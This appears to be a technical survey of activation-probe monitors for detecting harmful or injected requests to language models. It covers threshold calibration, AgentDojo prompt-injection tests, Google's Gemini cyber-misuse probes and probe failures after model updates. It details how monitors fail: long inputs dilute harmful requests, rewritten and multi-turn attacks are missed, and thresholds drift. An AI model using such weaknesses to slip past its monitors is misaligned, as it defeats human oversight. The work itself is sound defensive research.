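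The refusal results are stronger evidence. The published rates fit 12 false alarms among 493 benign requests at the 5% limit, but the formula gives the observed detection rate of 72% only if there were about 29. The formula was nearly right at the looser threshold and much too pessimistic at the stricter one, as expected when harmful scores are more spread out than benign ones. Allowing for unequal spreads does not fully remove the discrepancy, because a binormal curve through both refusal results has an AUROC of only 0.87, while the measured AUROC was 0.935.

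The cautious threshold explains part of the low detection on high-stakes requests. With only 69 benign calibration cases, the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest benign score. The threshold for the 10% limit was the third highest, and its false-positive rate on the test data was 2.3%, so it would have met the 5% limit there while detecting 74% of harmful cases instead of 64%. Gao could not have known this from 69 examples, but a larger calibration set would have justified a lower threshold. Even with an exact 5% threshold, the formula predicts that the monitor misses 22% of harmful cases, and more benign data would not have recovered those as easily.

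Calibration was less of a limitation on refusals, where there were 372 benign cases and the actual false-positive rates were closer to the limits. Gao later moved more of the available data into calibration, but detection still fell short of the target.

### Measuring only the low end of the curve

If calibration is adequate and detection is still poor, the developer needs a probe that better separates the highest benign scores from the harmful ones. The partial AUROC measures this separation. It is the average detection rate between two false-positive rates, calculated by dividing the area under the ROC curve between those rates by the difference between them.

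Narasimhan and Agarwal (2016), in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, give a small example in which the partial and full AUROC favour different classifiers. Each classifier ranks the same four positive and five negative cases, with the highest score in first place:

| | Places of the positive cases | Places of the negative cases | AUROC | Share of positives above every negative |
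|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 1st, 4th, 5th, 6th | 2nd, 3rd, 7th, 8th, 9th | 0.70 | 25% |
| Classifier 2 | 1st, 2nd, 7th, 8th | 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th, 9th | 0.60 | 50% |

The first classifier orders 14 of the 20 pairs correctly, and the second only 12. But if the operator can't accept any false alarms on these cases, the second detects twice as many positives. Its partial AUROC for false-positive rates from 0 to 20% is 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the first.

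Training a classifier to maximise the partial AUROC is harder than training it to maximise the full AUROC. The full AUROC counts every pair of a positive and a negative case, while the partial AUROC counts only pairs that include one of the highest-scoring negatives, and which negatives score highest changes as the weights change. Narasimhan and Agarwal developed an algorithm for this problem, and in most of their experiments, classifiers trained with it had a higher partial AUROC than classifiers trained for the full AUROC.

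Gao trained a refusal probe for low false-positive rates using a partial AUROC objective, which improved detection at the 10% false-positive limit but reduced it at the 5% limit. With 1,000 benign training examples, only the 50 with the highest scores affect a partial AUROC that stops at 5%.

### Agent tasks that differed from the calibration tasks

In the AgentDojo test, Gao used Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. The probe read the agent's activations after the agent received the planted instruction and before its next action. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent ignored the attacker, and as a detection if it flagged any attempt in which the agent obeyed. The same case could count as both, because the agent sometimes obeyed in one attempt and not in another.

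The 100 benign calibration cases were enough for both limits. For the 10% limit, the threshold was the fifth-highest score, so the false-positive rate should have averaged 5%. On the test, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The rate was probably higher because the test used different user tasks, which produced higher benign scores.

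At the 5% threshold, the probe had the opposite problem, raising no false alarms but detecting only 2 of 38 harmful cases. A second probe, which averaged the activations over all tokens instead of reading the last one, seemed more promising, with an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts. It detected none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold and 4 at the 10% threshold, again without false alarms. From that AUROC, the equal-spread formula predicts a detection rate of 48% at a false-positive rate of 2%, the average for the 5% threshold. The comparison is rough because the AUROC is calculated over attempts and the detection rate over cases, but the forecast would have been far too optimistic.

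AgentDojo groups its tasks by the software involved, and the errors were also concentrated in one group. At the 5% limit, all detections came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging program. The text-only monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on Slack tasks. A monitor can therefore stay within the limit on average and still give one group of users many false alarms.

The results also changed when Gao recalculated the thresholds using only the first 1, 3, 5 or 10 attempts at each case. With a 10% limit on false positives, the combined monitor's actual rate was 11% to 12% for 1 to 5 attempts and 20% for 10. When Gao used each of the ten attempts separately, the monitor's detection rate at the same limit ranged from 0% to 96%. Some of this variation comes from very small samples, such as the 14 harmful test cases in the first attempt.

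Even the full test had fewer harmful cases than Gao's minimum of 40. With 2 detections out of 38, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 18%. The tests on both agent benchmarks also used the same 7-billion-parameter model and layer, and the AgentDojo test covered only one kind of attack. The results show that a properly calculated threshold can fail on new tasks, but they are too limited to estimate how often this happens.

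One forecast from before the test did hold up. In cross-validation on the training data, adding activations to the text-only monitor lowered its AUROC slightly, from 0.902 to 0.888. On the test, the combined monitor detected one case fewer than the text-only monitor at the 5% limit and the same cases at the 10% limit. The developer of such an agent could have learned from the training data that the probe added nothing, but would have needed benign runs on tasks not used for calibration to discover the false alarms. Gao's 75 test cases were enough to reveal them, even though 38 harmful cases were too few to measure detection precisely.

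## Google's probes for cyber misuse in Gemini

Google had about 8,300 benign cases for setting each threshold on the probes it built to detect cyber misuse in Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Gao had at most a few hundred. Some of Google's probes still failed almost completely on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues, who published the results in January 2026, chose each threshold on one group of datasets and kept it fixed for test sets that all differed from that group, so their study provides both a forecast and an outcome.

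### The data

The probes read the activations for the user's input, from a layer halfway through the model. The training set had 3,175 examples, mostly short attacks and short benign inputs. Only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and none were long. There were nine test sets:

| Test set | Contents | Similar data used to set the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Short everyday inputs | Ordinary coding requests | Yes, but with no coding requests |
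| Security questions | Harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked | No |
| Security conversations | Harmless conversations about security over several turns | No |
| Long everyday inputs | Coding requests padded with code, over 900,000 tokens on average | No |
| Short attacks | Requests under 10,000 tokens, collected by security experts | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that start harmlessly and escalate | No |
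| Long attacks | Harmful requests placed before, after or among large amounts of code | No |
| Published jailbreaks | Short attacks disguised by publicly known methods | No |
| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories | No |

Kramár and colleagues built the long everyday inputs from the same coding requests as the short ones, so the two sets differ mainly in length. They discarded 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks because the harmful requests matched ones in the short training data. Almost all the published miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests the final test used 231 long attacks.

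### Choosing the threshold

Gao started from a limit on false positives. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight w is 50 for the false-positive rate on everyday inputs, 5 for a miss rate and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless security questions and conversations. Everyday inputs get the largest weight because they make up most of the traffic and attacks are very rare. An occasional false alarm is more acceptable on a question that resembles an attack.

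Validation data, which is set aside for choices such as the threshold, was available only for short everyday inputs and short attacks. The chosen threshold minimises (50F + 5M) / 55, where F is the false-positive rate on the everyday inputs and M is the miss rate on the attacks. Lowering the threshold reduces this weighted error only if each extra percentage point of false positives cuts the miss rate by more than 10 points.

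These weights apply to error rates, so how much a single error counts depends on the base rate of attacks. If 1 input in 100,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 is an attack, it counts as much as about 100. A developer who copies the weights for a service with a different base rate is therefore making a different judgement about the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms.

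### Short and long inputs

The table shows eight of the 13 probes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Monitor | False positives, short everyday inputs | False positives, long everyday inputs | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
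| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Rolling attention (the selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Probe found by automated search | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Results on short inputs did not predict how the probes would perform on long ones. The averaging linear probe and the attention probe missed nearly all the long attacks, while the 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged most of the harmless long inputs.

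Language models that read the text can have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

### How pooling causes these errors

A harmful request of 50 tokens makes up 5% of a 1,000-token input but less than 0.006% of a 900,000-token input. Averaging scores across the longer input therefore almost completely dilutes even very high scores on the request.

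An attention probe computes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. In each of its parallel scoring units, called heads, the weight of token j is proportional to exp(q·yⱼ), where yⱼ is the token's activations after a small neural network has processed them and q is a learned list of numbers. With this weighting, it takes a longer input to dilute the harmful tokens, but dilution still happens. If each of the 50 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they have 98% of the total weight in the 1,000-token input but only 5% in the 900,000-token input.

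Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to avoid this. Each head h has its own learned weights vₕ and keeps only its highest token score, and the probe adds up the results:

s = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Extra harmless text can't lower this score. *Speculative Probing* (2026), a later study that compares its method with MultiMax, describes MultiMax as designed to prevent signal dilution in long contexts. But extra text can raise the score, because each added token is another chance for a head to give a high value. If a probe has a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000-token inputs, and a 900,000-token input behaves like 900 independent ones, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%.

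Real text is repetitive, so the number of independent chances for a false positive grows more slowly than the number of tokens. About 150 independent short inputs would produce the 20-head MultiMax probe's increase from 1.1% to 82%, and about 27 would produce the increase for the other MultiMax probe in the table. A developer who knows that a probe uses a maximum can therefore predict that false positives will rise with length, but needs long benign inputs to find out by how much.

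The two kinds of failure may also need different remedies. The averaging linear probe flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of long everyday inputs, so at its threshold it could hardly tell them apart. The linear probe that uses the highest moving average still separated them well, but its scores had shifted upwards. The equal-spread formula gives it a d' of 3.5 on short inputs and 3.2 on long ones, and predicts that it would detect 81% of long attacks if a developer reset the threshold to give 1% false positives on long inputs.

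A developer could use a separate threshold for long inputs, since a monitor can measure an input's length before scoring it. The test set has 812 long everyday inputs, more than the 299 that Gao's method needs for a 1% limit. Kramár and colleagues used one threshold for all lengths and tried to make the probes less sensitive to length.

### Why the short results gave no warning

The 13 probes missed between 8% and 15% of short attacks, but between 0% and 99% of long ones. The probe that missed the most short attacks, MultiMax at 15.3%, missed almost no long ones. The rank correlation between the two miss rates is about 0.4, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 probes. Many of the differences on short attacks may also be noise. The published rates suggest a test set of 431 examples, which gives a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points.

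False-positive rates on short inputs were also a poor guide to those on long inputs. The averaging linear probe and the 20-head MultiMax probe both flagged about 1.1% of short everyday inputs, but on long ones the linear probe flagged 0.5% and the MultiMax probe flagged 82%.

Testing probes on data from the same sources as their training data could even favour the wrong design. Kramár and colleagues ran such a test on public text-classification datasets, using another Google model, Gemma 2 9B, and the ordinary attention probe was among the best. A developer relying on this test might have chosen that design, which went on to miss 88% of long attacks.

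The problem with maxima may also not show up in the AUROC on long inputs. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared ways of detecting false statements in long answers, and taking the maximum had the highest mean AUROC in all six conditions. This shows that a maximum can rank long texts well, but not that a threshold chosen on short texts will still work on them. The answers averaged fewer than 1,000 tokens, which is far shorter than Google's long inputs.

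A single weighted error can also be misleading, even when it includes long inputs. The published test errors match the formula above if the rates are first averaged within each of the three categories. In that calculation, one percentage point of false positives on long everyday inputs counts as much as 25 percentage points of misses on long attacks. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and MultiMax missed 0.4%, yet the attention probe had the lower overall error, at 3.5% compared with 5.4%.

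### Three repairs

The selected probe calculates an attention-weighted average over each rolling window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Text outside a window can't dilute a harmful passage within it, and a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens. The probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, compared with 88% for the ordinary attention probe, but its false positive rate on long everyday inputs was 1.2% rather than 0%. Because the test used 231 long attacks, the true miss rate for attacks of this kind could plausibly be between 1.5% and 6%.

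As another fix, Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 designs and arrived at some similar to MultiMax without being shown one. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks, but the search had used some long-input data to score candidates, so this result was not predicted from short inputs alone. During the search, AlphaEvolve appeared to close about half of the gap between the original probe and a perfect one, but in the final comparison overall error fell only from 3.5% to 2.5%.

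Training an attention probe on long inputs worked just as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks. The original attention probe therefore failed because of its training data rather than because attention cannot handle long inputs. But training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for a single input can cover a million tokens, and the full set did not fit in the memory of the processors used for training.

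Testing on long inputs takes much less work than training on them, because the developer runs each finished probe once without repeatedly adjusting its weights. Google also built its long test sets from existing short requests and public code. A developer can therefore check for this failure before release even if training on long inputs is too expensive. But Google's test inputs were close to the maximum length, so they give little direct evidence about other lengths, such as 50,000 tokens.

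### Choosing among 100 versions of each probe

Two probes with the same design and training data can behave differently because training starts from random weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. Their results show how well this choice carried over to the test sets:

| Design | Test error of the median version | Test error of the version chosen on validation data | Lowest test error of any version |
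|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention (selected) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MultiMax | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

Choosing a version on validation data usually helped a little, but the chosen version was often far from the best. For the linear probe with the highest moving average, the chosen version was slightly worse than the median. One attention probe had a test error of 1.8%, lower than any version chosen on validation data. It probably handled long inputs much better than the chosen one, but the validation inputs were too short to measure this.

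A probe's design affected its error more than its random initialization did. The median error was 2.7% for the rolling attention probe and 6.4% for the averaging linear probe, while choosing a version using validation data typically lowered the error by about 0.3 percentage points.

Two later choices make the published results somewhat less independent of the test data. Kramár and colleagues selected their probe after comparing test results, although their top three designs were statistically indistinguishable. They also raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. Under the original weights, the selected design flagged 0.2% of short everyday inputs instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, and 10% of long attacks instead of 3.0%.

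These two sets of results also test the equal-spread formula. Starting from the selected design's rates on short inputs under the final weights, the formula predicts a miss rate of 17% at the stricter threshold, which matches the measured rate. For the attention probe, it predicts 19%, and the measured rate was 19.5%. It overestimates the miss rate for the averaging linear probe, predicting 43% when the measured rate was 30%. The comparison is approximate because each set of weights may have led to a different version of the probe. The formula only converts rates from one threshold to another on the same data, so it could not have predicted the change from short to long inputs.

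### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade, a two-threshold version of McKenzie and colleagues' initial filter. The cascade raises no alarm if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and raises one immediately if the score is above the upper threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the cases in between.

To find the best pair of thresholds, their method starts by sending every case to Flash. It then lets the probe decide more of the lowest-scoring or highest-scoring cases at each step, choosing whichever end adds less error per Flash call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong.

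The best cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues say in most places that 8% of cases were sent to Flash, but in another they say 3%. The uncertainty is large, and most confidence intervals overlap. They also tried many thresholds on the test data, so the best result was not predicted in advance. They considered this acceptable because they were varying only one quantity.

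Dilution can push an attack's score below the lower threshold, so that the attack never reaches Flash. A developer therefore needs to test the lower threshold on long attacks, even if Flash handles long inputs well. The cascade will also cost more to run than it did in the test if many users ask harmless security questions that get intermediate scores, because Flash will have to examine a larger share of inputs.

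### Other kinds of input and actual deployment

Solving the problem of length did not solve the others. The table gives results for three probes and Flash on the remaining test sets.

| Monitor | False positives, security questions | False positives, security conversations | Misses, multi-turn attacks | Misses, published jailbreaks | Misses, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 11% | 8% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
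| Linear, highest moving average | 17% | 75% | 5% | 3% | 14% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 7% | 11% | 26% | 2.4% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 20% | 14% | 9% | 21% |

In this table, the linear probe with the highest moving average missed the fewest multi-turn and rewritten attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless security conversations. That figure appears to come from only 61 conversations, but it is high enough to show that the probe often mistakes a long discussion of security for an attack. Google chose rolling attention, which avoided most of those false alarms but missed more attacks.

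The selected probe missed 2.4% of the published jailbreaks, which are static attacks, and 42% of the rewritten attacks, which Kramár and colleagues call adaptive. The miss rate on static attacks is therefore not an upper bound on the miss rate when an attacker adapts to the monitor.

Kramár and colleagues give no error rates for the probes Google put into Gemini, so outsiders can't compare the test results with how the probes performed in use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the coverage and adversarial robustness of the company's later safeguards against cyber misuse.

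At its false-positive rate of 0.7% on short everyday inputs, the selected probe would raise about 70,000 false alarms on the invented service's 10 million exchanges. The rate in live traffic could be higher or lower, since the short test set contained only coding requests and the long one only inputs near the maximum length.

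## Probes kept in place while the model is updated

Kramár and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the inputs. A monitor's error rates can also change when the inputs stay the same but the developer updates the model. The probe keeps its weights w and threshold, but the updated model computes different activations for the same prompt. If a prompt's average activation vector changes by d, its score changes by w·d. Common updates include a new release, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), and quantization (storing the model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run).

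### Eighteen comparisons before and after an update

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim compared false-positive rates before and after 16 updates to public models of up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. For each case, they trained a linear probe on the old model to detect harmful prompts and set its threshold for 1% false positives on stored benign prompts. They then ran the same test prompts through both models. They averaged the results over five versions of each probe and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into calibration and test sets.

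In most of the nine Phase 1 cases, the update turned a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. Phase 2 also had nine cases, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The table shows seven of the 18 cases.

| Update | False-positive rate after, as a multiple of the rate before | Detection rate, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
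|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base models | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of chat training | 1.1 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
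| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The false-alarm rate rose most for the first update in the table, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple of 17 is an average of many ratios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages. A service with a million benign prompts a day would go from about 10,000 false alarms to about 151,000. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058 here, and it changed by no more than that in any of the 18 cases.

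The last update in the table may be more dangerous, because nobody would complain about it. False alarms almost disappeared, but the monitor went from catching three quarters of harmful prompts to just over a third.

Shire and Kim recorded many predictions in a private repository before they had the relevant results, but these counts are descriptive because they chose doubling and halving as cut-offs after the first Phase 1 scores existed, and classified the 18 cases once they had all the scores. They selected the Phase 2 updates using a rule written in advance but had no such rule for the Phase 1 updates, so eight in nine isn't an estimate of how often updates in general cause this problem.

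The difference between the phases is also hard to interpret. In Phase 1, both models received the bare prompt. In Phase 2, the chat models received it in their usual chat format, and both updates that doubled the false-positive rate also changed the text around the prompt. When Shire and Kim used probes that read only the last token of the formatted prompt, the rate didn't double in any Phase 2 case and fell to half or less in three, although they had also reselected the layers. A developer therefore can't assume an update will move the rate in a particular direction.

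### How a shift in scores changes the false-positive rate

Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. The threshold T does not move. The new false-positive rate is

1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)

If every score rises by δ benign standard deviations, a threshold that was z standard deviations above the benign mean is now z − δ above it. A rate of 1.01% corresponds to z = 2.32, and a rate of 15.12% to z = 1.03. A shift of about 1.3 standard deviations therefore accounts for the largest rise in the rate.

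If harmful and benign scores rise by the same amount while the threshold stays fixed, the detection rate and the false positive rate both go up, but the AUROC stays the same. The detection rate of the Mistral 7B probe seemed to improve from 40% to 79%, but most of this gain came from scores rising relative to the threshold.

The same shift does more damage at a lower false-positive rate, because a bell curve falls away more steeply further out.

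| False-positive rate before | After a shift of 0.3 standard deviations | After a shift of 1.3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9% (1.8 times) | 37% (7 times) |
| 1% | 2.1% (2.1 times) | 15% (15 times) |
| 0.1% | 0.26% (2.6 times) | 3.7% (37 times) |

The measurements follow this pattern. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases with thresholds set for 1% false positives, and in five with thresholds set for 5%. Shire and Kim did not test 0.1%, the rate Anthropic used for several of its classifiers, but the formula suggests that updates would multiply the false-positive rate by a larger factor there.

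However, a shift alone doesn't fully describe the largest rise. It would produce a rate of 37% at the threshold set for 5%, but the measured rate was about 26%. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of about half a standard deviation and a spread 1.8 times as wide would fit the measured rates at both thresholds.

Shire and Kim's two-moment model allows for both changes. It uses the first two moments of the benign scores, meaning their mean and their spread, and moves each old score x to

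μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of these moved scores that reach the threshold. Moving the scores keeps the shape of the old distribution, so the prediction doesn't require them to follow a bell curve.

Shire and Kim registered their predictions before any Phase 2 test scores existed, then tested the model on the nine Phase 2 updates at seven layers each. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of the 63 cases, above the 80% they had required. That figure overstates how well the model predicts, because the rate barely changed in most of these cases. In the 22 cases where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 17 (77%), compared with 9 for a model with only a shift. They chose those 22 cases after seeing the results,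 so the 77% is descriptive.

The two-moment model explains a change in the false-positive rate only after the fact, because it takes the new mean and spread from the same test prompts whose rate it predicts.

### Checking an updated model before release

A developer can instead use the stored benign prompts to forecast the probe's false-positive rate. They run these prompts through the updated model, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the new scores, and put them into the bell-curve formula for that rate. They do the same with the old scores and flag the update if the new estimate is at least double or at most half the old one. This check needs no new labels or live traffic, so the developer can run it before deploying the updated model.

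Shire and Kim compared this check with three others on the Phase 1 updates, this time at many layers, giving 156 cases. They counted a case as damaged if its false-positive rate on separate test prompts had doubled or halved. About two thirds were damaged.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05, or to below 0.70 | 2% | 100% |
| False-positive rate estimated from the mean and spread of stored benign scores | 92% | 90% |
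| Share of stored benign prompts that reach the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the benign scores | 97% | 54% |

These percentages are also descriptive, but Shire and Kim had correctly predicted that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would clear fewer undamaged cases than the estimated rate would. The test responds to a difference anywhere in the distribution. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new scores and the usual 5% significance level, it can detect a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations, which would raise a false-positive rate of 1% to only 1.5%. Doubling the rate would take a shift of about 0.27 standard deviations.

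Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain, but the count relies on very few prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, about ten are above the threshold before the update, whereas the mean and spread are calculated from all 1,000.

Like a monitor's alarms, these flags are less reliable when real problems are rare. In this test, about 95% of the estimated-rate check's flags were correct. If only one update in ten were damaging, about half of the same check's flags would be correct. A wrong flag does little harm if the response is to recalculate a threshold.

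After a model update, false positives can increase much more for some users than results on typical benign prompts suggest. When Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts was 1.2 times as high as before, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe questions in XSTest that contain alarming words. The developer would need a stored set of such questions to detect the larger increase.

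Comparing the two models' activations directly is less informative than either way of measuring the false-positive rate. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer on a standard similarity index, yet the false-positive rate tripled. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that updates rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 17° to 35°. AUROC changed little, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. If the safe and unsafe activations form two round clouds, a rotation by an angle θ reduces a probe's d' to cos θ times what a new probe could achieve, so a probe rotated by 30° keeps 87% of that d'. But the probes flagged 38% to 68% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the distilled models, which had been trained on another model's reasoning, up from 29% to 42%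 on the base models.

Knowing how much fine-tuning a model has received doesn't help much in predicting whether a probe will hold up. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps on each of three datasets, two about safety and one of general instructions. Measured on a logarithmic scale, safety training caused five to seven times as much threshold error as general training. But the error was largest after 25 steps for all three datasets, contrary to their registered prediction that it would grow with training. These findings are tentative because each dataset had only one training run, but they suggest that a developer should check the monitor after even a brief fine-tune, especially one on text similar to what the monitor looks for.

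### Resetting the threshold

When a check finds damage, the simplest repair is to choose a new threshold and leave the probe unchanged. The developer takes the updated model's scores for the stored benign prompts and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach. In the nine Phase 1 cases, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

This works whether the scores have shifted, spread out or changed shape, because the false-positive rate depends only on the benign scores and the threshold. The stored prompts need to resemble real benign traffic, and attackers should not be able to tamper with them.

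Those averages make a single reset look more accurate than it is. With 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation of the resulting false-positive rate is about 0.3 percentage points, or nearly a third of the target. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many benign examples are needed. To measure a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

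n = 4 / (r²p)

A rate of 1% needs 1,600 examples for an error of ±50%, 6,400 for ±25% and 40,000 for ±10%. A rate of 0.1% needs ten times as many. A developer with only 1,000 examples who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 1% can use Gao's method, which would put the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of about the tenth.

Berlin, who works on security software at Cisco, recommends recalibrating at every release and converting raw scores to a fixed scale on which a threshold of 0.5 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Customers can then keep the same settings when the model changes. In a test on credit card fraud, a threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate using 59,706 legitimate transactions had a rate of 0.1005% on new ones. Berlin treats the detection rate separately, as something the developer must measure before deciding whether to release a model.

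Resetting the threshold doesn't show how many harmful prompts the monitor misses, because the reset uses no harmful examples. If an update left harmful prompts with the same range of scores as benign ones, a reset would still produce a false-positive rate of 1%, but the monitor would detect only 1% of harmful prompts. In Shire and Kim's nine cases, detection after the reset ranged from 35% to 72%. For Mistral 7B it was 35%, compared with 40% before the update and 79% after the update at the old threshold. On the second dataset it fell from 71% to 63%. In the other seven cases it was close to its old level or higher. To find out whether detection has fallen, the developer has to run labelled harmful prompts through the updated model.

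*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) uses artificial scores to show when resetting a probe's threshold is enough. When the scores only shifted, accuracy at a fixed threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. For a large shift, a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy, but it recovered only 17% to 37% when the signal became weaker relative to the noise. Varshney suggests plotting each prompt's new score against its old one and fitting a line to help distinguish a shift from a weaker signal.

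*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a case of partial recovery. After fine-tuning had compromised a model, a reset based on benign prompts raised a probe's mean balanced accuracy from 0.602 to 0.713. Chance is 0.5, so the monitor was still weak.

### When the ranking gets worse

The AUROC rule in the comparison above comes from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 and an operational failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. The study covered only probes with an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. It tested four kinds of monitor on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, with up to 12 updates, six layers and five versions of each probe, for 2,520 cases in total.

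Quantization caused a big drop in 1.9% of 840 cases and no operational failures. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, caused a big drop in 43% of cases, and LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model did so in 54% of cases. About 14% of probes became unusable after each kind of fine-tuning.

The damage also depended on what the monitor was meant to detect. The table compares the typical loss of detection with a prediction from the equal-spread formula, using Duan's median AUROCs.

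| Monitor | Cases with a big drop | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false positives | Predicted change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points | −10 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points | −10 points |
| High-stakes requests | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points | −13 points |
| Requests a model should refuse | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points | −7 points |

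The formula works well for two of the four monitors and is too pessimistic for the others. The comparison is rough because the median changes in AUROC and detection may come from different cases. A cut-off of 0.05 for a big drop in AUROC can be too lenient. The high-stakes monitor's median loss of 0.014 falls below it, but the monitor misses another 12 of every 100 high-stakes requests. Resetting the threshold would not recover these losses, since they are already measured at a false-positive rate of 1% after the update.

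Duan also tried to predict the change in AUROC before testing the probe on the updated model. The predictor used the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original error rates, and measurements of the old activations, such as the distance between the average activations for harmful and benign prompts. Duan compared it with simple lookup tables, which predict the average change seen in similar cases.

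| What the predictor had not seen in training | Rank correlation, best lookup table | Rank correlation, best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| A whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One kind of monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One of the two models | 0.64 | 0.67 |

These correlations are high enough for deciding which monitors to test first, which is the use Duan recommends, but they do not provide an error rate. The advantage over a lookup table was smallest for a new model, which matters to a developer who has never updated that model before. Most of the predictive power came from basic facts about the case. Adding the probe's error rates and the activation measurements raised the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.70 in ordinary cross-validation.

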